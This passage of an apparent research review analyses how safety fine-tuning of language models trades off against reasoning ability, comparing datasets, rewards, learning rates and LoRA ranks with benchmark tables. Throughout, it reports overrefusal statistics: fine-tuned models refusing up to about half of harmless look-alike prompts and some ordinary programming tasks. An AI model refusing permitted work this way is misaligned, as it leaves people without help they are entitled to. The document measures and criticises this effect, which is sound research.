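| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 83.2 | 70.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 16.7 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 45.1 | 54.9 | 51.2 |
| MBPP | 38.9 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 28.3 | 29.9 | 28.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 17.4 |
| Unsafe rate, StrongREJECT | 63.6 | 46.6 | 4.8 | 53.4 | 37.7 | 1.9 |
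| Unsafe rate, WildJailbreak | 50.4 | 38.8 | 3.2 | 51.2 | 37.2 | 2.8 |

The gains are weak evidence that safety data improves reasoning. R1-7B's HumanEval score rose by 24 points with SafeChain and by 23 with the GPT-3.5 answers. Neither dataset is likely to have taught the model that much programming, so the original score may have been low for some other reason, such as the layout of the model's answers. On AIME, R1-8B went from solving 5 problems to 13 in a single run, while R1-7B went from 12 to 10. On MATH-500, one model solved one more problem than before and the other solved 17 fewer.

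The claim that SafeChain did little damage is better supported, but SafeChain also did little to improve safety. After training on 40,000 examples, R1-7B still gave harmful answers to 47% of the StrongREJECT questions. Sun and colleagues later found that a model trained on SafeChain answered 59% of harmful prompts safely, up from 52% before training. It refused only 2% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. SafeChain may have few side effects simply because its overall effect is so weak.

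The two groups also used the dataset differently and trained different models, so both sets of measurements can be right. Huang and colleagues sampled only plain harmful requests, so their 1,000 examples contained none of the helpful answers that make up more than half of the full set. Those answers include long reasoning that ends in help, and training on them probably counteracts a habit of cutting reasoning short. R1-7B and R1-8B come from the same family as R1-70B, which generated the answers. DeepSeek32B, which Huang and colleagues tested, is also from that family, and it answered only two fewer GPQA questions correctly after training on SafeChain.

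### Rewriting safety answers in the model's own words

Huang and colleagues suggested that safety data might do less damage when it resembles what the model would have written itself. Xie and colleagues, including Huang, tested this with a method called distribution-grounded refinement. They give the target model an existing safety example and ask it to express the reasoning "in your own words", then do the same with the final answer. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions instead of following them, a filter replaces it with the original text. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the resulting dataset as usual.

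The main experiment fully fine-tuned s1.1-7B for five epochs at the same learning rate as Huang and colleagues. It covered DirectRefusal and two other datasets of about 1,000 examples, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. STAR-1 has reasoning based on written safety policies, and R1-ACT follows a fixed three-step structure. The reasoning column averages GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The unsafe rate comes from BeaverTails, and we calculated the trade-off figures.

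| Training data | Reasoning average | Unsafe rate | Points lost per point of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 55.1 | – |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 1.9 | 0.17 |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 17.1 | 0.45 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 4.8 | 0.27 |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 40.0 | 2.43 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 39.9 | 1.02 |

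Rewriting the answers in DirectRefusal recovered about three quarters of the lost reasoning performance and left the unsafe rate nearly unchanged. It also weakened resistance to jailbreaks, lowering safe answers on WildJailbreak from 98.8% to 91.2%. On s1.1-32B, the reasoning average fell from 68.4 to 47.0 after training on the original data, but only to 60.1 after training on the rewritten data. Safe answers on WildJailbreak were 91.6% with the original data and 82.0% with the rewritten data.

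This is an experiment, since the requests stayed the same and only the answers changed. But besides matching the answers more closely to the model's style, rewriting also replaced one sentence repeated 1,000 times with varied and presumably longer reasoning. That second change could also explain the gains, and it fits the results quite well. Reasoning improved by 30 points for DirectRefusal and 21 for R1-ACT, which both follow a template, but by only three for STAR-1, which does not. To separate the two explanations, a different model could rewrite DirectRefusal with the same length and variety. If style mismatch is the cause, those rewrites should help much less.

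Xie and colleagues also report that models lost more reasoning ability when their outputs had drifted further from the original model's. They measured drift by comparing the original and fine-tuned models' answers to MATH-500 problems. A model that answers a mathematics problem with "I should not answer this question!" scores badly on both similarity and accuracy, so the two scores are bound to be correlated, and the drift measure describes the lost ability more than it explains the cause.

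### A partial dose series

The same paper contains the closest thing to a dose-response curve for the tax. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on 100, 300 and 600 original DirectRefusal examples, and accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600. The scores appear to be for MATH-500, on which the model scored 81.4% before training and 10.2% after 1,000 examples. In a second series, they kept the total at 600 examples and raised the share of rewritten ones from zero to 100%, which increased accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%.

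The run with 600 original examples should be the same in both series, but the scores are 16.4% and 29.0%. The gap suggests that repeated runs can differ by more than ten points, or that the settings differed. A comparison with Huang and colleagues shows a similar discrepancy. Both papers trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with apparently the same recipe, but MATH-500 fell from 91.6% to 48.8% in one paper and from 92.6% to 74.4% in the other.

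With that caution, we can estimate the dose that halves the score. We use the same formula as for look-alikes, again assuming a fall towards zero with h = 1, but start from 81.4% instead of 12%. The score at 100 examples gives an estimate of about 230 examples, the two scores at 600 give 150 and 330, and the score at 1,000 gives about 140. In this setting, a few hundred examples were enough to halve the model's mathematical ability.

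Harmful answers fell at far smaller doses. With only ten DirectRefusal examples, the unsafe rate on BeaverTails dropped from 55.1% to 5.7%, which is 92% of the reduction that 1,000 examples produced. Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. Overrefusal also appeared early, with the model refusing 48% of the harmless XSTest prompts after ten examples and 50% after 1,000. With R1-ACT, it refused 56% of them after training on ten harmful requests, but only 19% after training on the full set, which also includes harmless requests. Reasoning wasn't measured at ten examples, so it is unknown whether so small a dose would have avoided the safety tax.

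### Training with rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, which should reduce the mismatch from the start. Sun and colleagues built their method, SAVeR², on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Sun and colleagues first fine-tune the model on 100 STAR-1 prompts so that it begins to reason about safety. A language model then grades the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests on whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers something useful. The training data also include mathematics, programming and general questions with checkable answers. They select prompts of moderate difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a prompt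 on which all its answers earn the same reward.

The last component deals directly with the tax. Let g_s be the gradient for safety and g_r the gradient for reasoning, both pointing in the direction that training subtracts from the weights. For a small step with learning rate η, the safety part of the update reduces reasoning performance by approximately

−η · (g_s · g_r)

The loss is positive when the two gradients point in conflicting directions, which makes their product negative. In that case, the method replaces the safety gradient with

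g′ = g_s − [(g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] · g_r

which removes the conflicting part and keeps the rest. With two weights, g_s = (−3, 4) and g_r = (2, 0), the product is −6 and g′ is (0, 4). The step still improves safety, with a gradient of length 4 where it had been 5, and no longer pushes against reasoning.

The guarantee covers only small steps and only the kinds of reasoning in the training data. Sun and colleagues bound the remaining loss by a sum that grows with the square of the learning rate. They also favour reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient. This preserves more of the safety signal but protects the most vulnerable kinds of reasoning less.

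The table shows three DeepSeek models' average scores on five capability tests. The GRPO column shows results for a simpler version that rewards only whether the response is safe.

| Model size | Before | SAVeR² | Simple GRPO | Fine-tuning on STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 43.5 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 72.5 | 68.7 |

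SAVeR² raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8 and lowered its average capability score by 0.7 points. Its LiveCodeBench score fell more, from 39.8% to 33.7%, although that is only about one standard error if the test had 166 problems, as seems likely from the scores. Sun and colleagues also trained DeepSeek's full 671-billion-parameter R1 model, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

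It is unclear how much of this is due to the gradient correction. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH-500 instead of 93.1%, and 32.5% on LiveCodeBench instead of 33.7%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The mixed data, the rewards and the choice of base model may matter more. Even plain fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered this model's scores by only four points on average and by 2.4 on MATH-500, whereas it lowered s1.1-7B's MATH-500 score by 27 points in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

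Avoiding the tax did not prevent overrefusal. SAVeR² produced a model that refused 48% of harmless test prompts when the training data had no harmless look-alikes. Adding look-alikes cut the refusal rate to 22%, but the average safety score on two tests fell from 99.0 to 96.1.

Reinforcement learning can also incur the safety tax. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with GRPO and a reward for both safety and helpfulness. The model's score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 88.0%, while its unsafe rate barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%.

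Latif and colleagues' own method, ESPG, uses no gradients. It adds random noise to the weights to create 30 variants of the model, scores each one, and moves the weights towards the better variants. After each update, it pulls the weights part of the way back to their starting values. With 30 training prompts, half of them harmless, ESPG lowered the unsafe rate to 9.9% and kept the mathematics score at 92.5%. Without the pull towards the starting values, the unsafe rate was 13.8% and the mathematics score was 91.5%. They trained only one model per method and gave GRPO different data and a different budget, so the comparison doesn't establish that ESPG is better. The five-point loss under GRPO is ten problems, or about 1.7 standard errors.

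### Why some tests barely move

Safety fine-tuning does not typically cause losses of 30 or 40 points. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on their dataset of safety examples and look-alikes, and separately on TRIDENT-Edge.

| Test | Before | Mixed dataset | TRIDENT-Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.4 | 66.9 | 66.3 |
| GSM8K | 85.7 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| MATH-500 | 57.3 | 55.2 | 54.5 |
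| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 87.8 | 88.4 | 87.3 |

Fine-tuning on the mixed dataset lowered scores by about two points or less on every test. Only the MMLU drop is clearly larger than sampling error, which is small on MMLU because the test has about 14,000 questions.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found losses of similar size with DPO. Its method sorts the preference pairs from easy to hard and trains in three stages. DPO penalizes a model for moving away from a reference copy, and this method replaces that copy after each stage, so the model can move further in total. Compared with standard DPO, the staged method cut harmful answers from 23.5% to 9.9% on average across three models and lowered MMLU by 0.9 to 3.0 points. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, changed by between −3.2 and +0.9. The full safety tax would also include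 any capability lost to standard DPO itself, which the paper does not report.

The type of test explains part of the contrast with reasoning models. For example, the benchmarks on which Bianchi and colleagues found flat scores never required the model to write an answer. Reasoning models lost up to 23 points on GPQA, even though it is multiple choice, because they work through each question before choosing.

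Long reasoning may also magnify small losses in accuracy. Suppose a solution is correct only if every step is, and safety training lowers the chance of getting a step right from 99.5% to 98.5%. The success rate then falls from 95% to 86% for a ten-step solution, and from 61% to 22% for a 100-step solution. Real models notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but the same damage could still barely lower MMLU scores while sharply lowering AIME scores.

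The choice of test can't fully explain the difference, because GSM8K accuracy fell by two points in Li and colleagues' experiment but from 81.0% to 26.6% when Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal. Li and colleagues trained a chat model, which doesn't produce long reasoning that training on one-sentence refusals could overwrite. Their training was probably gentler too. If they kept their main settings, they used a fifth of Xie and colleagues' learning rate and two epochs instead of five.

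## Learning rate and number of passes

Differences in learning rate and number of steps may partly explain why Li and colleagues measured much milder losses than Xie and colleagues.

### Dose given and exposure reached

Pharmacologists distinguish the dose a patient takes from the exposure, which is how much of the drug reaches the blood or tissue over time. *Implementation of pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic strategies in early research phases* (Tuntland, Ethell and colleagues, 2014) defines pharmacokinetics as the course of concentration over time and pharmacodynamics as the course of effect over time. Two common measures of exposure are the area under the concentration curve, which gives the total, and the peak concentration.

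Wang, Zhang and Tiwari (2025), in *The benefit of dose-exposure-response modeling in the estimation of dose-response relationship*, give a formula for the average concentration under repeated dosing. Without its random term, it is

C = F · D / (Cl · τ)

where D is the dose, F is the fraction that reaches the bloodstream, Cl is the rate at which the body clears the drug and τ is the time between doses. A patient with half the usual clearance reaches twice the concentration on the same dose.

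In safety fine-tuning, the learning rate and the number of steps largely determine how strongly the dataset affects the model. The effect also depends on the model's original training, which Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) link to forgetting in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of that training leaves the weights in a sharper region, where small changes affect the error more, so the model forgets more during fine-tuning. The same data and settings can therefore cause more forgetting in one model than in another.

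### Two rough measures of exposure

The simplest measure is the learning rate summed over all steps:

S = η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T

S, the sum of the learning rates over all T training steps, is η × T for a constant rate η. If the rate starts at η and follows a cosine curve down to zero, S is about half that. S resembles the area under a drug concentration curve, and the highest learning rate resembles the peak concentration.

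With Adam, a weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so S is a rough upper limit on how far any weight can move. After 300 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.000001, the limit is 0.0003. If each step were equally likely to raise or lower the weight, it would typically end up only √300 × 0.000001, or about 0.000017, from its starting value.

The other measure is the distance between the weights before and after training, ‖W_after − W_before‖, which is the square root of the sum of squared weight changes. Unlike S, it accounts for steps that cancel out.

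S is hard to compare between optimizers. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found that the best learning rate for Muon, a newer optimizer, was about a third of the best rate for AdamW, a common version of Adam. S also doesn't distinguish a few large steps from many small ones. In the same paper, a constant rate worked better than a cosine schedule in all six comparisons at 0.0001 and worse in all six at 0.001. A constant rate roughly doubles S, which helps when the rate is too low. At 0.003, the constant-rate runs became unstable.

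Neither measure captures the direction of the change. In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a single layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat to reduce overrefusal by moving the model's internal activity for harmless prompts away from a "refusal direction". Training layer 13 raised compliance with harmless look-alikes from 61.5% to 90.7%. Training layer 5 or layer 25, apparently with the same learning rate and number of epochs, changed compliance by no more than half a percentage point. Prompts also needed shifts of different sizes, and the model produced nonsense when Dabas and colleagues tried to shift them all by the same amount.

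Another weakness of distance is that it is a result of training rather than a setting. Wang and colleagues note that in drug trials, older patients may clear a drug slowly and also have a higher risk of some adverse events for unrelated reasons, which makes the drug look more harmful than it is. Similarly, unusual training data might both move the weights further and damage the model in some other way. Experimenters can avoid this bias by assigning learning rates and step counts and comparing outcomes between those settings.

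### A grid of 108 runs

Li and colleagues searched for good training settings before they built their dataset. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had no earlier safety training on 1,200 plain harmful requests from WildJailbreak, paired with answers that often begin with a stock refusal. The search combined six learning rates (0.000001, 0.000002, 0.000005, 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005) with one, two or three epochs and six batch sizes (8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 examples, split evenly across eight processors).

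Every run used the same 1,200 examples, but we calculate that the number of steps ranged from 5 to 450 and that S varied by a factor of about 4,500.

Li and colleagues measured the unsafe rate of all 108 models on plain and jailbreak prompts from two benchmarks, SALAD-Bench and S-Eval. They tested overrefusal on the 250 harmless XSTest prompts for only 60 of the models, covering the four lowest learning rates but not the two highest, where side effects are most likely. They detected refusals with a list of typical phrases.

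To rank the 60 runs, they used the F1 score,

F1 = 2 · R · P / (R + P)

where R is recall (higher when the model is safer) and P is precision (higher when it refuses fewer harmless requests). F1 is low if either part is low. A model with R = 98% and P = 44% scores about 61%, well below the simple average of 71%.

The best score came from a learning rate of 0.000001, one example per processor and two epochs. Li and colleagues describe performance across the 60 runs as consistently good, which suggests that a broad range of settings works about equally well. These settings may have come first partly by luck. With 250 prompts, an overrefusal rate of 30% has a standard error of about three percentage points, and the best of 60 noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

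The winning run had the lowest learning rate and the smallest batch in the grid, so a lower rate might have done better. But its S was well inside the range the grid covered, and several other runs had almost the same S, as this table of our calculations shows.

| Learning rate | Examples per batch | Epochs | Steps | S at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 8 | 2 | 300 | 0.00030 |
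| 0.000002 | 16 | 2 | 150 | 0.00030 |
| 0.000005 | 64 | 3 | 57 | 0.00029 |
| 0.00001 | 128 | 3 | 30 | 0.00030 |

If S fully measured exposure, these four models would behave alike. Large differences between them would mean that step size or batch size matters in its own right.

### Two recipes compared

Li and colleagues used the winning recipe to compare ways of selecting 1,200 examples. For their main comparison of datasets, they used a learning rate ten times as high and batches of 32. Both experiments started from the same model and included random samples from TRIDENT-Core. The main comparison also included the whole dataset. We calculated the steps and S assuming a constant learning rate. If all three runs used their software's default cosine schedule, each S would be half as large and the ratios would stay the same.

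| | 1,200 random | 2,400 random | All 26,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Steps | 300 | 150 | about 1,630 |
| S | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | about 0.016 |
| Unsafe rate, SALAD-Bench jailbreaks | 19.68% | 2.50% | 2.16% |
| Unsafe rate, SALAD-Bench plain | 3.49% | 1.74% | 1.14% |
| Unsafe rate, S-Eval jailbreaks | 24.34% | 9.96% | 8.33% |
| Unsafe rate, S-Eval plain | 8.02% | 3.30% | 2.15% |

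The run with 2,400 examples had half as many steps as the run with 1,200 but five times the S, and its unsafe rate on SALAD-Bench jailbreaks was about an eighth as high. The learning rate, batch size and number of examples all changed between these runs, and each configuration was run only once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

Still, the extra examples probably explain little of the difference. At the higher learning rate, going from 2,400 to 26,000 examples lowered the unsafe rate on the same jailbreaks by only 0.34 points. In Li and colleagues' earlier sweep at the lower learning rate, the benefit of more data had also nearly levelled off by 1,200 examples, although that sweep used a different dataset and an easier test.

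The size of the drop also limits the shape of the curve. On an Emax curve with h = 1, multiplying exposure by five can bring the unsafe rate at most five times closer to its floor. The rate fell by a factor of 7.9, so h must be at least 1.3 (log 7.9 / log 5), even if the floor is zero. Otherwise, either S understates the real difference in exposure or the additional examples helped after all.

Differences in data quality showed more clearly at low exposure. With the gentle recipe and 1,200 examples, Li and colleagues' own selection method, which favours prompts that cover many kinds of risk in few words, gave an unsafe rate of 10.02% on SALAD-Bench jailbreaks, against 19.68% for the random sample. They chose the recipe partly because it made such differences easier to see. At high exposure, even random samples came close to the lowest unsafe rates.

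The stronger recipe left overrefusal high, so safety alone doesn't make it the better one. Li and colleagues report no overrefusal rate for the 1,200-example run.

### High learning rates and forgetting

Training on new material can erase old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, show that much of this loss depends on the learning rate and batch size. Their new tasks were chemistry questions, software tool use, bar exam questions, general knowledge (MMLU) and following precise instructions (IFEval), and they did not train on safety data.

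The table compares a gentle and an aggressive setting for five combinations of model and task. Every run used two epochs of full fine-tuning, and each result is an average over three runs. We calculated S relative to the gentle setting. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Learning rate | Batch | Relative S | Gain on new task | Change in other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
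| Llama 8B, MMLU | 0.00001 | 16 | 1 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| | 0.00005 | 128 | 0.6 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 0.00002 | 16 | 1 | +6.2 | −2.7 |
| | 0.0001 | 128 | 0.6 | +4.3 | −24.0 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 0.00002 | 16 | 1 | +24.6 | −3.9 |
| | 0.0001 | 128 | 0.6 | +26.3 | −20.8 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 0.000005 | 32 | 1 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
| | 0.00005 | 128 | 2.5 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen 7B, tool use | 0.00001 | 16 | 1 | +25.1 | −1.4 |
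| | 0.00005 | 64 | 1.3 | +26.1 | −10.7 |

In the first three comparisons, the aggressive setting had a lower S than the gentle one but caused far more forgetting. Forgetting therefore followed the peak learning rate, not S. Batch size also differed between the settings, but Joshi and colleagues varied it separately as well. At moderate learning rates, smaller batches, which mean more steps and a higher S, usually matched or improved the gain without extra forgetting.

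How far the weights moved was no better as a warning sign. Joshi and colleagues measured this distance in three ways and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not.

Rofin and colleagues offer an explanation for the effect of learning rate. They trained four one-billion-parameter models on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations meant to teach models to be helpful and harmless, and measured general abilities but not refusals. At the same training error, models trained with higher learning rates had lost more ability, and the main directions of their internal activity had rotated further from the original.

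The rotation of the model's internal activity grew roughly in proportion to step size, while the reduction in error grew more slowly. For example, a step of size 1 might lower the error by 0.75 and rotate the activity by one degree, while a step of size 2 might lower the error by 1.0 and rotate the activity by two degrees. Lowering the error by 3 would then take four small steps and four degrees of rotation, or three large steps and six degrees.

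A lower learning rate does not always avoid the trade-off. On the bar exam task, Joshi and colleagues' best balance for ordinary fine-tuning gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 points on other abilities. When they capped that loss at three points, the gain shrank to 7.3 points.

These results suggest that some of the safety tax may come from the training recipe. Huang and colleagues used full fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.00005, which the aggressive setting also used in three of the comparisons above. A lower rate might have preserved more reasoning, but the data clearly mattered too, because SafeChain did much less damage than DirectRefusal at the same rate.

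As with the safety tax, the size of the drop depended on the type of test. At the highest learning rate Joshi and colleagues used, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests with written answers and by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. Two of the written tests measured safety behaviour, so a later round of ordinary training at a high learning rate can also undo part of what safety fine-tuning achieved.

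To find a good setting with fewer training runs, Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest batch size and doing a binary search over learning rates, moving to a lower rate whenever other abilities fall by more than two points. On their tasks, this meant testing four configurations instead of 21. For safety fine-tuning, the abilities to protect would have to include answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

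### Learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning

O'Neill and colleagues planned 1,008 runs on nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using data from four business customers. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 0.001 at every model size, while full fine-tuning did best near 0.00003. LoRA's best rate was thus about 33 times higher, compared with 10 times higher in Thinking Machines' rule of thumb.

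Safety data may need lower learning rates than the 0.001 that O'Neill and colleagues recommend. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Full fine-tuning scored highest at 0.00001, with 86.8 points. LoRA scored about 86 at both 0.000025 and 0.0001, but only 68.0 at 0.001. Classifying a prompt is a different task from answering it, so these scores don't establish the best rate for refusal training.

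Earlier safety experiments with LoRA used learning rates well below 0.001. Bianchi and colleagues used 0.0001, and Guan and colleagues used 0.00005 for DPO. If the best rate for refusals is close to O'Neill and colleagues' value, those models had low exposure for their number of examples, and their dose-response curves would shift to the left at a higher rate.

The useful range of learning rates can be narrow. In *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the average accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B with LoRA was 66.2% at a rate of 0.00005, 77.6% near 0.0002 and 61.1% at 0.0005. The best rate also differs between versions of LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that many versions reached similar peak scores when the rate was tuned for each, although one needed a rate less than a tenth of standard LoRA's. Comparing two methods at the same rate can therefore favour the one that rate suits better.

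Comparing methods at different learning rates is also unreliable unless both rates are tuned. Dabas and colleagues trained their own method at 0.00001 and ordinary supervised fine-tuning at 0.001. Average compliance with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones was 90.7% for their method and 81.3% for ordinary fine-tuning, but some of that gap could come from the hundredfold difference in learning rate.

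| Experiment | Trained on safety data? | Measured refusals? | Compared learning rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dabas and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, one rate per method |
| *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* | Yes, for a classifier | No | Yes |
| Rofin and colleagues | Partly | No | Yes |
| Joshi and colleagues | No | Yes, as an existing ability | Yes |
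| O'Neill and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| *One Rate Is Not Enough* | No | No | Yes |
| *Learning Rate Matters* | No | No | Yes |

### More passes and early stopping

Extra epochs show the model the same examples again without adding information. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs. In every case, error on held-out examples was lowest at around two epochs and then rose, while task scores held steady or improved. General instruction-following declined in about half of the cases. For one model and task, the instruction-following score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight.

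For the same number of steps, training on new examples instead of making repeated passes over 5,000 examples lowered the held-out error in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

Early stopping means ending a run, or keeping an earlier checkpoint, once some measure stops improving, usually the error on held-out examples. In safety fine-tuning, that error measures how well the model reproduces refusals, but not whether it has begun to refuse harmless requests or reason badly. A developer would also need to test overrefusal and reasoning at each checkpoint.

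Stopping early also can't make up for a learning rate that is too high. Joshi and colleagues found that catastrophic forgetting began early in training, so fewer epochs would not have prevented it. Overrefusal may start just as soon, since Qwen2.5-1.5B became more likely to refuse ordinary prompts early and midway through safety fine-tuning. A third epoch at a low rate also could not match the gains that Joshi and colleagues got from two epochs at a higher rate.

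With a cosine schedule, an early checkpoint differs from the final model of a shorter run because its learning rate has not yet fully decayed. The decay seems to matter. After eight epochs on one task, O'Neill and colleagues measured an instruction-following score of 0.39 for a model whose learning rate had decayed and 0.15 for one trained at a constant rate, although their held-out errors were nearly the same. They trained only one model with each schedule.

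Saved checkpoints would be more useful for comparing learning rates. Rofin and colleagues compared models at equal training error, and a safety experiment could compare them at an equal unsafe rate. Researchers would train models on the same examples at several learning rates, find the checkpoint in each run where the unsafe rate first falls to, say, 5%, and compare overrefusal and reasoning at those checkpoints.

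## Adapter rank

The rank of a LoRA adapter limits the directions in which training can change a model's weights, but not the size of the change. Rank is therefore more like a drug's selectivity (how few kinds of receptor it acts on) than its dose.

### Directions and size

A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix by ΔW = b aᵀ, where a and b are vectors (lists of numbers) that training adjusts. For an input x, the layer's output changes by

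ΔW x = (a · x) b

A rank-1 update always changes the output along b, and the product a · x sets the strength of the change. Doubling b doubles the effect and leaves the rank at 1, so a low-rank update can be large. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on refusals. LoRA changed the weights more in most layers, yet the LoRA models kept more of their abilities.

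A low rank doesn't guarantee selectivity either. Suppose a · x is 1.0 for a harmful request, 0.8 for a harmless look-alike and 0.05 for a mathematics problem. The adapter hardly affects mathematics, but it pushes the look-alike towards refusal 80% as strongly as the harmful request, and a higher dose increases all three effects in proportion. An adapter with a second direction could cancel part of the push on the look-alike. Real models have dozens of layers and can separate prompts better than this example suggests, but a very low rank could still protect reasoning while causing overrefusal.

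### Scaling that looks like an effect of rank

Raising the rank r while keeping α fixed shrinks LoRA's multiplier α/r. According to Thinking Machines, this makes little difference at first because the product BA is a sum of r rank-1 terms, and the first training step changes each term by the same amount on average. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the expected update doesn't depend on rank. In the company's experiments, the early learning curves were almost identical at ranks 16 and 256.

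However, the total size of the update depends on rank. The r terms point in largely unrelated directions, so their sum grows roughly as √r, and dividing by r leaves an update proportional to 1/√r. The table shows our calculation for α = 16.

| Rank | Multiplier α/r | Approximate early update size, relative to rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

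*A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) argues that dividing the adapter's update by its rank, r, slows learning at high ranks, so high-rank adapters do no better than very low-rank ones. It suggests that this led Hu and colleagues to conclude wrongly that very low ranks suffice. The paper proposes rsLoRA, which divides by √r instead.

The multiplier also varies between safety studies. It is 16 for a rank-1 adapter with α = 16, and 0.25 in *Refuse without Refusal*, which used the same α at rank 64. A fair comparison of ranks would tune the learning rate separately for each one, as *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* does by searching from 0.00001 to 0.01. The two rank sweeps on refusal data described below kept α at 16 and apparently used the same learning rate at every rank.

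### Rank-1 adapters on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether LoRA can avoid the safety tax. They trained three models on DirectRefusal, the dataset that had caused large capability losses in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The models had 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters and had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran full fine-tuning for five epochs and LoRA for ten, saving a checkpoint after every epoch. They plotted each checkpoint's safety on StrongREJECT against its scores on AIME, GPQA and the programming tests HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

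The first version of the paper used rank 4. The best 7-billion-parameter LoRA checkpoints matched or slightly beat the original model on every test except GPQA, where they scored slightly lower. They scored about three percentage points lower on safety than the fully fine-tuned model. LoRA made the 14-billion-parameter model about as safe as full fine-tuning did and reduced its reasoning ability a little, while full fine-tuning reduced it much more. The 2026 revision lowered the rank to 1, added the 8-billion-parameter model and reported the same pattern with BeaverTails as the safety test.

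In a comparison of ranks 1, 4, 8 and 64 on the largest model, reasoning declined as rank increased, though only slightly between 1 and 8. Safety dropped noticeably between ranks 4 and 64, and full fine-tuning was safer than rank 64.

The smaller multiplier at rank 64 could explain the loss of safety, but not the loss of reasoning, which a weaker dose should have spared. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that optimization is harder at intermediate ranks. Chance could also have contributed if they trained only one model per rank. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), compliance with harmful requests varied by a median of five points, and by up to 26, across three runs that differed only in their random seed. Those runs used harmless training data, so the spread for refusal training may differ.

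A larger problem with the comparison to full fine-tuning is that both methods used a learning rate of 0.00005. LoRA needs a rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning does, so this rate was low for LoRA and high for full fine-tuning. We calculate from the batch sizes that LoRA took twice as many steps on the 14-billion-parameter model and four times as many on the 7-billion-parameter one. If each LoRA step counts as a tenth of a full fine-tuning step, LoRA's exposure was still only about 20% to 40% of full fine-tuning's. A run of full fine-tuning at 0.000005 would show how much of LoRA's advantage comes from the lower exposure.

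Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not measure overrefusal, but their programming tests hint at it. The standard software for these tests starts the model's answer with a sentence announcing a Python script. They removed that sentence because it made the fully fine-tuned model write code when it would otherwise often have refused. Some of the safety tax under full fine-tuning is therefore overrefusal of programming tasks. The sentence also made the original reasoning models skip their reasoning, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect this explains the oddly low programming scores that Jiang and colleagues reported for models before SafeChain training.

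### How many directions refusal needs

To count the directions in an update, Xue and Mirzasoleiman used its stable rank,

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

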